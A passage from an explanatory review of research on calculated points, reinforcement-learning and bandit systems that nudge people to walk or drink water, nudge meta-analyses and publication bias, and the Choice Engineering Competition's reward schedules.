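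About half of the 450 players received "optimal brain points" for each choice between the familiar method and the search. These points combined the immediate result with the expected gain in the value of the player's skills. Among players who had not tried a letter key on their first move, brain points raised the share who tried one later from 32% to 46%. The share who found the right key rose from 15% to 24%, but this increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0523).

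Average scores doubled from 24 to 48. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this increase, but that corresponds to a one-sided test, which counts only evidence of an improvement. A standard two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is weaker evidence.

The control group saw the game's ordinary costs and rewards, with nothing in place of the brain points. The game introduced the brain points as a measure of the value of learning a new skill, and played a pleasant sound when they rose and an unpleasant one when they fell. The explanation or the sounds might have encouraged people to search even if the numbers had been wrong. Xu and colleagues call their experiment simplistic. They recommend comparing the method with simpler points, and then testing it on real students, before making practical recommendations.

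### Three weeks of drinking water

*Gamification of Behavior Change* reports the most realistic trial, which concerned the habit of drinking water. The trial recruited people online in late 2021 to use a chatbot for 40 days. Each participant chose a daily moment for drinking water, such as the first bite of lunch, and the chatbot asked daily for the first 21 days whether they had done it. One group received reminders, encouraging messages and calculated points, a second received the reminders and messages without the points, and a third received only the daily question and a neutral reply.

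People with points reported drinking their water on an average of 14.71 of the 21 days, compared with 11.64 days in each of the other groups. Reminders and encouragement without points made no detectable difference. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable result afterwards. However, the group sizes in the paper's abstract add up to 142 people, but its methods section describes 132 recruits, of whom 118 entered the main analysis.

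A more serious problem is that the trial relied on participants' own answers to the chatbot and did not measure how much water they drank. In the group with points, answering yes earned points and answering no lost them, while answers in the other groups had no such consequence. Some of the three extra days could therefore reflect a change in what people reported rather than in what they drank. The temptation to lie may have been slight, because the points had no cash value and the final payment depended on continuing to answer, whatever the answer was.

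Missing answers could also have affected the comparison, because a day without an answer could not count as a success. People who received reminders and encouragement without points used the chatbot on about 14% fewer days than people who also received points, which may explain part of the difference in reported success between those two groups. Less frequent use does not explain why the third group reported less success than people with points, since those two groups used the chatbot about equally often.

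The advantage was no longer detectable after the points stopped. In the week before the trial, all three groups had drunk their water on about two days. In the two later weeks surveyed, they reported drinking it on about five days a week, with no significant difference between the groups. Habit strength, measured by questionnaire, also improved in every group, with no extra improvement from points.

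This result has at least three possible explanations. The points may have had a real effect that ended when they did, much as the hospital patients' behaviour declined when researchers suspended the tokens. The points may have affected only what people reported. Or the trial may have been too small to detect a lasting benefit, as the researchers themselves caution, because they had fewer than 30 complete sets of data per group. Whichever is right, setting a specific intention and answering a daily question accompanied most of the lasting change, and both cost almost nothing to provide. Whether they caused that change is uncertain, because every group did both.

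The trial did not compare the calculated points with any other points. The researchers suggest that giving the same message after every success is mathematically equivalent to giving the same number of points, which would make the second group a test of equal points, but they say this interpretation still needs testing. Reading "That's wonderful!" may feel quite different from seeing a score rise. A trial that compared the calculated points with a flat 5 points a day, or with points for an unbroken streak, would test whether the formula matters for habits.

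### The missing field test

None of these trials tested the to-do-list software on goals people had entered for themselves. The essay experiments came closest, but the researchers chose the tasks, knew what each was worth, and had estimated beforehand how hard people would find each one. Real users have to supply much of that information, and their estimates may be poor.

Lieder's team in Tübingen intended to fill this gap. *Article about To-Do List Gamification Project in Scientific American* (Rationality Enhancement Group, October 2019) announced that the team was developing an app for everyday use, would evaluate it in field experiments, and was looking for volunteers. The team does not appear to have published results from those experiments.

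Its later publications on the software report tests of the computation instead. Consul and colleagues checked their points on 28 invented to-do lists. *Leveraging AI for Effective To-Do List Gamification* (Consul, Stojcheski and Lieder, 2022) measured how large a list the method could handle. These results matter to anyone building the app, since a method that takes hours to update a list would be useless. But they are evidence only that the software solves its own model, which may not resemble a person's week.

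No independent team appears to have replicated the flight, essay, spaceship or water experiments. Lieder took part in all of them and helped to invent the method. That is normal for a new idea and is no reason to dismiss the results, some of which the team reproduced itself. For example, building the points into the payoffs helped in both flight experiments. Still, other researchers might compare the method with stronger alternatives or test it on tasks that suit it less well. *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related experiment in which people touched targets on a screen in 15-second games, but the task and the way of setting the rewards are too different for it to count as a replication.

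### Two studies from 2026

Two recent studies by other teams bear on the wider idea that immediate rewards improve how people work, although neither used the Tübingen method.

Ozaslan, Sadraddini and Marti (2026), in *Gamification Box*, tested a program that alternates periods of work with rewards the user enjoys. For five minutes, 118 people at a university alternated between memorising meaningless syllables and taking short breaks. During the breaks, one group watched a video of their choice and the other watched a public service advertisement. The group that chose their video rated the task more fun (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4). They recalled about 8.2 of the 20 syllables, compared with 7.6, but the difference was not significant, and they were no better at recognising the syllables.

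The videos came after a fixed time, however well or badly someone had done, so they gave people no information about what to do next. The study shows that people can enjoy a task more without doing it better. Ozaslan and colleagues suggest that enjoyment might keep people working for longer and eventually improve their results, but five minutes was too short to find out. Enjoyment was the only questionnaire measure that differed significantly between the groups, and participants with videos did not report significantly less boredom or effort.

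*Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* (Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues, 2026) is closer to calculated points because participants saw a score after every action. The researchers asked 353 people to design chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique by adjusting features such as colour, material and leg type. Participants worked for five minutes without a score, then five minutes with one. For about half, the score measured how closely the chair resembled those that an earlier group had designed for the same goal. The rest saw a score that behaved similarly but favoured arbitrary features, chosen at random for each person.

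Average scores rose by 19.12 points with the relevant score and by 9.64 with the arbitrary one. People said they consulted both kinds about equally, but those with the arbitrary score did not simply follow it. When the researchers rescored their chairs with the relevant measure, the chairs had also moved towards the assigned goal. This suggests that people with a clear idea of what they want can partly resist a bad score, at least over five minutes with nothing at stake.

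It is less clear whether the relevant score produced better chairs, because the study measured success with that same score and did not ask independent judges whether the chairs looked cheerful or dependable. The phase with a score also always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Each person's designs became somewhat more alike, but much less than if everyone had copied the highest-scoring chair. Some participants wrote that the score guided them or gave them confidence, while others wrote that it made them anxious or reduced their sense of control.

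Participants found the relevant score more helpful than the arbitrary one when they were designing cheerful or dependable chairs, but not unique ones. The relevant score rewarded resemblance to other people's chairs, so it was poorly suited to designing a unique one.

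## Learning from each person when and how to intervene

The designers of calculated points had to assume in advance how people would respond. The water-drinking chatbot, for example, used one rate of habit formation for everyone. Other systems assume less at the start and learn from each response. Most trials of these systems concern walking, partly because a phone or wristband can count steps, so researchers don't have to rely on what people report.

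These systems work in a loop. Each morning, a walking app might check the day of the week and how much a person has walked lately, then choose whether to send a message, set a step goal, offer a payment or do nothing. It counts her steps over the next 24 hours and uses the result to update its estimate of what works for someone in her situation.

### Contextual bandits

The simplest way to run this loop is with a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. In the contextual version, the best machine can depend on the situation.

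Suppose an app can send a woman one of two messages. Message A tells her how many steps she took yesterday, and message B suggests a walk to clear her head. On weekdays, A adds 100 steps on average and B adds 300, while at weekends A works better. The app doesn't know these effects. On Monday it sends A, and she walks 100 steps more than usual. On Tuesday it sends B, but it rains and she walks 500 fewer. If the app always chose the message with the better record, it would probably send A every weekday from then on and never discover that B works better on those days.

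The app therefore needs some randomness. One method, called epsilon-greedy, usually picks the option with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. Another, Thompson sampling, picks each option with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. It would give more chances to a message that did poorly on one rainy day, but would rarely send one that had failed fifty times.

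Sending messages at random times also keeps the comparison fair. If the app sent messages only on sunny days, the effect of the weather would look like an effect of the messages. The app must also send nothing on some days, or it cannot learn whether sending a message works better than sending none. *Micro-randomised* trials build this in by randomising each person repeatedly. *Feasibility of mHealth Strategies to Promote Use of Wrist-Worn Alcohol Biosensors* describes one in which an app makes a random choice every morning and evening for 30 days and sends nothing a third of the time.

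### Changing a person's patience or the burden of a task

A bandit can learn that a message works without any theory of why. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) proposes Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning, a method that starts from a theory. It treats the person as a planner in a Markov decision process who fails to reach her own goal either because her discount factor is so low that distant benefits hardly count, or because the task feels too unpleasant (its "burden").

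The AI can intervene on either the discount factor or the burden. To raise the discount factor, it might guide a person through imagining a future event as if it were happening now. To lower the burden, it might offer a badge, an encouraging message or cash.

In a simplified version of their model, a patient with an injured shoulder has to do a series of exercise sessions, each of which brings her one step closer to recovery. A session has a burden of 2, recovery is worth 10, and giving up is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.5. When she is one session away from recovery, carrying on is worth −2 + 0.5 × 10 = 3, so she does the session. When she is two sessions away, carrying on is worth −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so she gives up.

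| Sessions left | Value of carrying on | With discount factor raised to 0.7 | With burden lowered to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −2.25 | −0.95 | −0.5 |

She needs no help with one session left, either intervention is enough with two left, and neither is enough with three left. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for the AI in their model always divides into these three windows, though some may be empty. If both interventions would work, the AI uses the cheaper one. If intervening is expensive, it may also wait until she is closer to the goal, even though it could already get her to act. The people furthest from their goals may therefore get no help, which is efficient in the model but would be hard to defend to a patient.

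Two equally impatient people can also need different plans. Nofshin and colleagues compare two simulated people who both have a discount factor of 0.1. For the person with a burden of 2, the AI should intervene only at the last step before the goal, by raising the discount factor. For the person with a burden of 0.3, the AI should lower the burden at the first two steps, use either intervention at the next two, and do nothing at the last step.

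Starting with a theory helps the AI learn quickly, which matters because a real patient may give it only tens or hundreds of chances to learn before she loses interest. In simulations where people behaved as the model assumes, this method learned faster than the alternatives, one of which needed hundreds of episodes to do better than chance. But the reported results exclude simulated people whom even an ideal AI could not have helped. When the burden varied randomly from one moment to the next, as it might with mood, even an AI that knew the person's true parameters struggled. Nofshin and colleagues left tests on real people to later work.

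The model assumes that each intervention wears off by the next step and works as well the hundredth time as the first. Nofshin and colleagues say that an AI should use the method only with people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal. Following this rule is up to whoever deploys the system, because the mathematics would work equally well if an operator entered a goal of its own.

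### Does learning beat a random schedule?

People who receive messages chosen by a learning system may walk more than people who receive none only because any messages would help. To test whether the learning itself helps, a trial also needs a group that gets similar messages on a random or fixed schedule.

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large trial with both comparisons. The team, mostly from Google, randomised 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups for 60 days in 2024. One group got no nudges. The others got one message a day, at 6 am or 3 pm, from a bank of about 155 messages on six themes, such as planning or the benefits of exercise. For the random group, the theme and time were random. For the fixed group, the choice favoured themes that matched the obstacles each person had reported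 in an initial survey, and the times they preferred.

For the last group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time. It based each choice on information such as the person's age, weight, recent steps and past messages. The team retrained it every week on data from everyone in the group. Its reward was the percentage change in a person's steps from their usual level before the trial, measured over the 24 hours after a message.

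| Difference in daily steps | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned nudges compared with none | +296 | +210 |
| Random nudges compared with none | +78 | +63 |
| Fixed nudges compared with none | +58 | +75 |
| Learned nudges compared with random | +218 | +147 |
| Learned nudges compared with fixed | +238 | +135 |

In the first month of the PEARL trial, the learned nudges beat all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin. In the second, they significantly beat only the group without nudges. The researchers had chosen four other comparisons as their main test, all in month 2: random nudges against none, and each pair of the three nudged groups. None of these showed a significant difference. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that learning helped in the first month, but leaves open whether it still helped in the second.

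The analysis covered only 7,711 people, or 57% of those randomised. The rest had withdrawn, supplied too little data or turned out to be ineligible. If the nudges affected who stayed, the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable. The researchers also registered the trial only retrospectively.

People without nudges also walked more, going from about 5,660 steps a day to 6,050 in the first month, perhaps because of the spring weather or because they had joined a study. An operator without a control group could easily have credited its messages with this increase of 390 steps a day, which is more than the learned nudges added.

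It is also unclear how personal the learned nudges were. The bandit relied most on people's earlier steps, weight and age. Compared with the random schedule, it sent 10% more messages about ability and 7% more in the later time slot. It may mostly have learned what works for the average Fitbit user. The trial could not test this because it had no group that received only the best message for the average person.

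The fixed nudges, which drew on an established theory of behaviour change, did no better than random ones. Many of them were about people's physical surroundings, the type of message users rated worst. Comments suggested that these messages often wrongly assumed there were pavements or stairs nearby.

#### Text messages for diabetes and depression

The most favourable evidence for learned messages comes from a smaller trial, DIAMANTE. In *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) spent 24 weeks following 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, recruited in English and Spanish through public clinics in San Francisco and online. Everyone got a weekly text asking about their mood. Two of the three groups also got daily texts with feedback on their steps and some encouragement. A bandit using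 Thompson sampling chose the type and timing of these daily texts for one group, and they were random for the other. Both methods could leave out the feedback or the encouragement.

The estimated trend for learned messages was a gain of 606 daily steps over the trial, or 19%. This was significantly steeper than the trends in the other groups. Adding each group's gain to its estimated starting level gives a less impressive picture:

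| | Daily steps at the start | Gain | Daily steps at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned messages | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood text only | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

The group with learned messages started lowest and finished only about 50 steps ahead of the group with random messages. The starting differences were not significant and may have arisen by chance, in which case some of the first group's later gain may be a return to its usual level. The analysis also allowed people to differ in their starting level but not in their trend, which tends to make differences between trends look more certain than they are.

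People whose messages were chosen by the bandit also received more of them. The bandit left out the feedback 6% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the random schedule, and left out the encouragement 9.3% of the time, compared with 24.3%. A random schedule that sent as many messages might have done equally well. The trial was meant to recruit 276 people. Among the participants recruited online, the trends did not differ significantly between groups.

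#### A larger trial without a clear benefit

Several of the same researchers then tested algorithm-chosen messages for mental health. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, asked 1,121 adults to rate their mood by text every day for 60 days. One group did only this. A second group also received random tips based on psychological therapy, and a third received such tips chosen by an algorithm to raise their mood ratings. Depression scores fell by 27% with algorithm-chosen tips, 23% with random tips and 24% with no tips, but these differences were not significant. Anxiety scores showed a similar pattern, just short of significance (p = 0.053).

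One likely problem is that the algorithm learned about each person only from that person's replies. It had seven message options, including no message, and three times of day, so in 60 days it could try each of the 21 combinations only about three times. The PEARL team avoided this by pooling everyone's data, at the risk of learning more about the average person than about any individual. In a later exploratory analysis, people with milder depression did improve more with learned tips than with random ones, but the researchers had not predicted this.

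Random messages did not clearly do better than the control condition in any of these three trials. Sending people sensible advice every day seems to achieve little by itself, at least when it comes from a bank of stock messages.

### Goals that move and payments that come at once

A system can also adapt to a person without a bandit algorithm. *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* describes a rule that raises or lowers each person's daily step goal based on her last nine valid days. Such a rule might set tomorrow's goal at a level she exceeded on four of those days. It doesn't estimate which intervention works best, but it keeps the goal within reach of someone who walks 4,000 steps a day and would probably ignore a target of 10,000.

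*Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) reports a year-long trial with 512 adults who were not active enough. Half had adaptive goals and half had static ones. Within each half, some people received financial rewards immediately and others after a delay. All participants wore activity trackers.

Adaptive goals got people moving on more days than static ones. The odds that someone did at least one spell of brisk activity on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with static goals. They rose by a factor of 2.16 with immediate payment and 1.77 with delayed payment. On days when people were active, those paid immediately increased their activity by 16.54 minutes, compared with 9.91 minutes for those who had to wait. Present bias would predict these larger increases with immediate payment, and it is also why the hospital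 schemes used tokens.

In ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022), Marc Adams, who led the team, singled out adaptive goals with immediate payment as the best combination. Yet that group gained 16.52 minutes on active days, almost exactly the same as the average for all participants who were paid immediately. Adaptive goals seem to have helped people start walking, while immediate payment seems to have kept them walking for longer. Because every group had some kind of goals and payments, the trial shows which versions work better but not how much people would have walked without either.

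### How a short-term target can mislead the system

A bandit scores each message by the response that soon follows, so it is as myopic as the worker in the to-do-list model and can make the same kind of mistake.

Suppose a message adds 300 steps if the person received none the day before, but only 100 if she received one, because she is getting tired of them. Sending a message always adds more steps that day than not sending one, so the bandit sends one every day. Over ten days this adds 300 + 9 × 100 = 1,200 steps, while a message every second day would add 5 × 300 = 1,500. The bandit chooses the worse schedule because its reward for today's message does not account for the steps that message takes away from tomorrow's.

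Dropout is harder to detect. A message might get most people walking but annoy one in fifty so much that they delete the app. Those who leave supply no more step counts, so the system records only the extra steps of those who remain and sends the message more often.

Participants in real trials show signs of fatigue. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* cites two six-week studies in which messages increased walking but the effect faded. In one of them, HeartSteps, suggestions raised step counts by 24%, with most of the response near the beginning. In the mental health trial, people who received only the mood questions answered 81% of them, while those who also received tips answered 74% to 76%.

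The PEARL bandit had to send a message every day, so it could not have learned to send fewer. Lee and colleagues suggest that its advantage shrank in the second month because its reward covered only the next 24 hours and ignored whether people stayed engaged. That is plausible, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance. The DIAMANTE bandit could skip messages but did so less often than the random schedule. The extra messages may have been useful, but a system with a one-day target would tend to send more messages even if they were wearing people out.

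#### Planning for 36 weeks

Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, describe a system designed around this problem. It decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest some activity. Its target is how people say they feel about being active in a weekly survey, since people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up. (A target based on ratings has its own risk, because a system can learn to influence the ratings.)

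The system also estimates how useful each person finds the app, from signs such as whether she opens it, wears the wristband and answers surveys. In its model, a badly timed suggestion can make the app seem less useful this week and exercise less appealing the week after. To signal this harm to the algorithm sooner, Liu and colleagues add a pseudo-reward based on the change in perceived usefulness. It has the potential-based form from the shaping theorem, used this time to help an algorithm account for delayed effects.

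In a simulation, a version of the algorithm with a weekly discount factor of 0.9 did better than one with 0.5. With 0.5, an outcome three weeks away counts for only an eighth of its value, so the algorithm largely ignored the later effects of its suggestions. But even with the pseudo-reward, the 0.9 version did no better than deciding by coin toss whether to make each suggestion. The only version that beat the coin toss also divided each week's result among that week's 12 decisions, using evidence such as the steps taken in the four hours after each decision. Its advantage was small unless the simulated suggestions had strong effects.

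The simulation uses data from 28 people, so these rankings could change. Liu and colleagues planned to start the real trial, ADAPT, in autumn 2026 with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about 75 of whom would get the learned suggestions for 36 weeks. The system will keep the chance of sending a suggestion between 10% and 90%, so that researchers can still estimate the suggestions' effects late in the trial.

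### Language models as coaches

All of these systems choose from a short list of options. A language model could instead write a new message for each person and discuss it with her. In PEARL, language models drafted some of the messages, but experts checked them beforehand and the bandit chose only the theme and time.

There is little evidence yet on whether a language model does better as a coach. A 2026 review, *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, found 13 studies with a median of 66 participants. Only three measured activity objectively, and only two followed people over time. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of an app that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, but contains no results.

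Free conversation also makes the learning problem harder. A bandit can compare 12 options because it tries each one many times. A language model may never send the same message twice, so its designers must decide which messages count as similar, perhaps by topic or tone, before they can estimate their effects.

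## Defaults, targeted nudges and hidden reward schedules

The walking systems chose among messages that had little effect when sent on a random schedule. Better timing can improve a weak nudge only to a limited extent, so it matters how effective nudges are in general. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022, when Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and estimated an average effect of d = 0.43.

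The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. If people's daily steps had a standard deviation of 3,000, a d of 0.43 would mean 1,290 extra steps a day. Later that year, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and put the average at 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. In the steps example, 0.04 would mean 120 extra steps a day.

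### Publication bias

The estimates differ because Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null or negative ones. This bias distorts small trials the most. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1. In a trial with 50 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the estimate up or down by about 0.2, so only a result of about 0.4 or more is statistically significant. If researchers publish only their significant successes, every published small trial will overstate the effect at least fourfold. With 5,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to about 0.04, so most trials will produce a significant estimate close to the true effect, and researchers will publish it.

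Statisticians have two main ways to correct for publication bias. They can estimate how much a significant result improves a study's chances of publication, or they can check whether less precise studies report larger effects and estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. Maier and colleagues averaged over models of both kinds, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best.

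Their title is easy to misread as evidence against an average effect. They found no evidence either way, because the data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the evidence weakly favoured a real effect.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also estimated an average effect of about zero. A recent reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), disputes how both teams reached that figure. Their models are based on the assumption that the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about as many nudges must backfire as succeed. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the models imply that a great many backfiring nudges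 were never published. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most do very little and some do a lot. The published data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

This is a fair criticism of the estimate of zero. Replication Index also calculates the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction, 0.26 under the model of Maier and colleagues and 0.44 under the other. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because discarding the negative half of a bell curve centred on zero always leaves a positive average, and an operator choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will work in the intended direction.

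One way around the problem is to study a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos did this by obtaining the full records of two "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for governments. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the records covered 126 randomised trials and 23 million people.

| | Trials in academic journals | Trials by the nudge units |
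|---|---|---|
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attributed the gap mainly to selective publication and to academic trials that were too small. The nudge units' effect of 1.4 percentage points was statistically very clear, and it can be worth having. A letter that costs almost nothing and goes to a million people would get 14,000 more of them to act. The 1.4-point figure is probably the best single guide available to what an ordinary nudge will do at scale.

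### Defaults and reminders

The 8.7-point average is a rough guide, though, because it combines very different results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that nobody can sensibly compare them.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. If an employer enrols its staff in a pension unless they opt out, someone who never opens the letter ends up with a pension. A reminder to enrol still leaves her with a form to fill in. If the default raised enrolment by 30 percentage points and the reminder by 1, the average of 15.5 would not describe the effect of either.

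Maier and colleagues ran their correction separately for each broad type of nudge:

| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the options, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

The analysis found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance. The evidence for structure was inconclusive, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial benefit. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average of 0.58 for defaults alone, but this is based on only 14 results, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. So defaults are the most promising kind of nudge, though nobody has measured their advantage precisely.

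Larger syntheses have not resolved the argument. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and "boosts", which try to build people's skills. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it, and the unexplained variation between effects was about twice as large as the corrected average. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 1,638 studies of nudges alone, with about 30 million participants. Its average effect of 0.27 became 0.29 under one method of correction and 0.004 under another, though the researchers warned that such corrections can go too far. When the result depends this much on the method, more of the same data probably won't help, and a good trial of the particular nudge is more informative than any average.

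According to the same article, a default works without repetition, while an energy company has to keep sending home energy reports to maintain their effect. Once the reports stop, the effect fades by 10 to 20 percent a year.

### What an algorithm adds

Most nudges are the same for everyone, but an algorithm can tailor them to each person. A pension provider could predict what each employee would choose after careful thought and make that the default, so that a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old start in different funds. A shop or a to-do app could put a different option at the top of each person's list.

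People tend to keep a default even when it is wrong for them, so a system that learns from their behaviour can count the effects of its own influence as their preferences. The to-do app could make the same error with its points. To check a personal default, the operator has to vary it at random for some people or ask them.

An algorithm can also select whom to nudge, which matters when money or attention is limited. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used data on more than 53,000 community college students in New York to test the obvious rule of starting with the people who seem to need a nudge most.

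#### Reminders about student aid

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, sent extra emails and text messages to randomly selected students before the June priority deadline. In the texts, they told students that they could reuse last year's tax information, that many people finished within 30 minutes, and that free help was available on campus. One text included the student's name and the words "NOT RENEWED". The control group received only the college's usual emails.

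The reminders raised the share of students who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 points before rounding) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points). Both gains are far above the nudge units' average, perhaps because these students had applied before and presumably wanted the money.

Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the colleges could have reminded only half of the students in 2017. They compared several ways of choosing that half.

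To choose by need, they trained a model on the control group to predict how likely each student was to file without a reminder, and picked the students with the lowest chances. To choose by effect, they used a method called a causal forest, which repeatedly splits students by characteristics such as age, grades and credits to find groups in which the reminders had different effects. It does this 3,000 times on different samples of the data, then estimates the effect on each student by comparing similar students who did and did not get reminders.

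These estimates were noisy, so the researchers also tried a simpler model that combined the two ideas. It starts from a student's predicted chance of filing and assumes that a reminder raises every student's log-odds by the same amount. This changes the chance of filing most for students who start near 50%. If the log-odds rise by 0.3, for example, a 5% chance becomes 6.6%, a 50% chance becomes 57.4%, and a 95% chance becomes 96.2%.

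| Which half gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of filing | Less than a third |
| Random half | Half |
| Largest effect, according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effect, according to the combined model | About 75% |

Targeting the students least likely to file did worse than choosing students at random, probably because a text message could not get many of them to file. Some had dropped out, and the reminders did less for students who were no longer enrolled. Targeting the students *most* likely to file worked well, although nobody could have known that without the experiment. Ascarza found something similar in 2018 in a customer retention programme, where targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by estimated effect.

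No college used these rules to send reminders. Athey and colleagues could still evaluate them because the original reminders were sent at random, so whichever half of the students a rule picked included some who had received reminders and some who had not. They built each rule on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, to guard against rules that fit only the data they were built on. This test does not account for changes from one year to the next, and the average effect nearly doubled between 2017 and 2018.

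For cheap text messages, targeting is also the wrong policy. The researchers found no sign that reminders put anyone off, so a college that reminded only the best half would lose a quarter of the benefit and save very little. Targeting is better suited to expensive help, such as an hour with an adviser. But the students in the deepest trouble may then be the last to get help, like the shoulder patients in the model of Nofshin and colleagues. A college that wants the most applications should choose different students from one that wants to help those most at risk, and the algorithm cannot determine which goal a college has.

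### The Choice Engineering Competition

An operator can also influence choices by changing when each option gives a reward, without changing the layout or messages. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to see how far this could shift people's choices between two options with the same total reward.

Each participant made 100 choices between two options on a screen, trying to collect as many rewards as possible. Each option carried a reward, worth one cent, on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. After each choice, participants learned whether they had received a reward but not what the other option would have paid. The competitors decided which trials carried the rewards, and won by getting people to choose one side, the target, as often as possible.

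Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two kinds of designer. One kind uses psychological principles. For example, because first impressions count, this designer might put all of the target option's rewards at the beginning and all of the other option's at the end. The other kind, whom they call a choice engineer, uses a mathematical model of how people choose and searches for the schedule that the model predicts would sway choices most. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules.

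They illustrated the difference with a simulated player that used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. The first-impressions schedule led the player to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%, but one optimised for a different model of choice reached only 53%, slightly less than the first-impressions rule of thumb.

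The competition had separate tracks for fixed schedules, which designers wrote in advance, and adaptive ones, which could respond to each choice a participant made. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, assigning more people to the entries that were doing well.

#### Fixed schedules

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), by Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. They report that the best schedule came from CATIE, a model Plonsky designed with Ido Erev. CATIE combines several tendencies, including following trends, repeating the previous choice and exploring. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone.

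The winning model's lead over intuition may have been small. In *Behind RaCaS*, a member of a rival two-person team writes that its best fixed schedule got people to choose the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the winner. The team used no mathematical model. It put the target's rewards early and placed many of the other side's rewards where it thought people would miss them, guessing that people rarely switch right after winning. This result is compatible with the university's account if the university's comparison was with intuitive schedules as a group.

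#### The adaptive winner

The same team won the adaptive track, again with a psychological principle. When they tested their fixed schedules on colleagues, the colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team wondered whether a pattern might itself attract people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the resulting algorithm, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick").

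RaCaS rewarded people who stayed with the target in a regular rhythm that changed as the session went on:

| Trials | Rewarded choices of the target |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every 2nd |
| 12–25 | Every 3rd |
| 26–40 | Every 4th |
| 41–60 | Every 5th |
| 61–80 | Every 4th |
| 81–100 | Every 3rd |

A participant who had just worked out one reward pattern soon faced a different one. If she tried the other side, the pattern paused until she committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the algorithm made the rewards easier to get.

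RaCaS still had to assign 25 rewards to the other side. It placed them on trials where it predicted the participant would choose the target, so that they would go unseen, and left any remainder until the end of the session. Both sides had the same number of rewards, but from what participants could see, the target gave rewards more often. The less often participants chose the other side, the more of its rewards the algorithm could hide.

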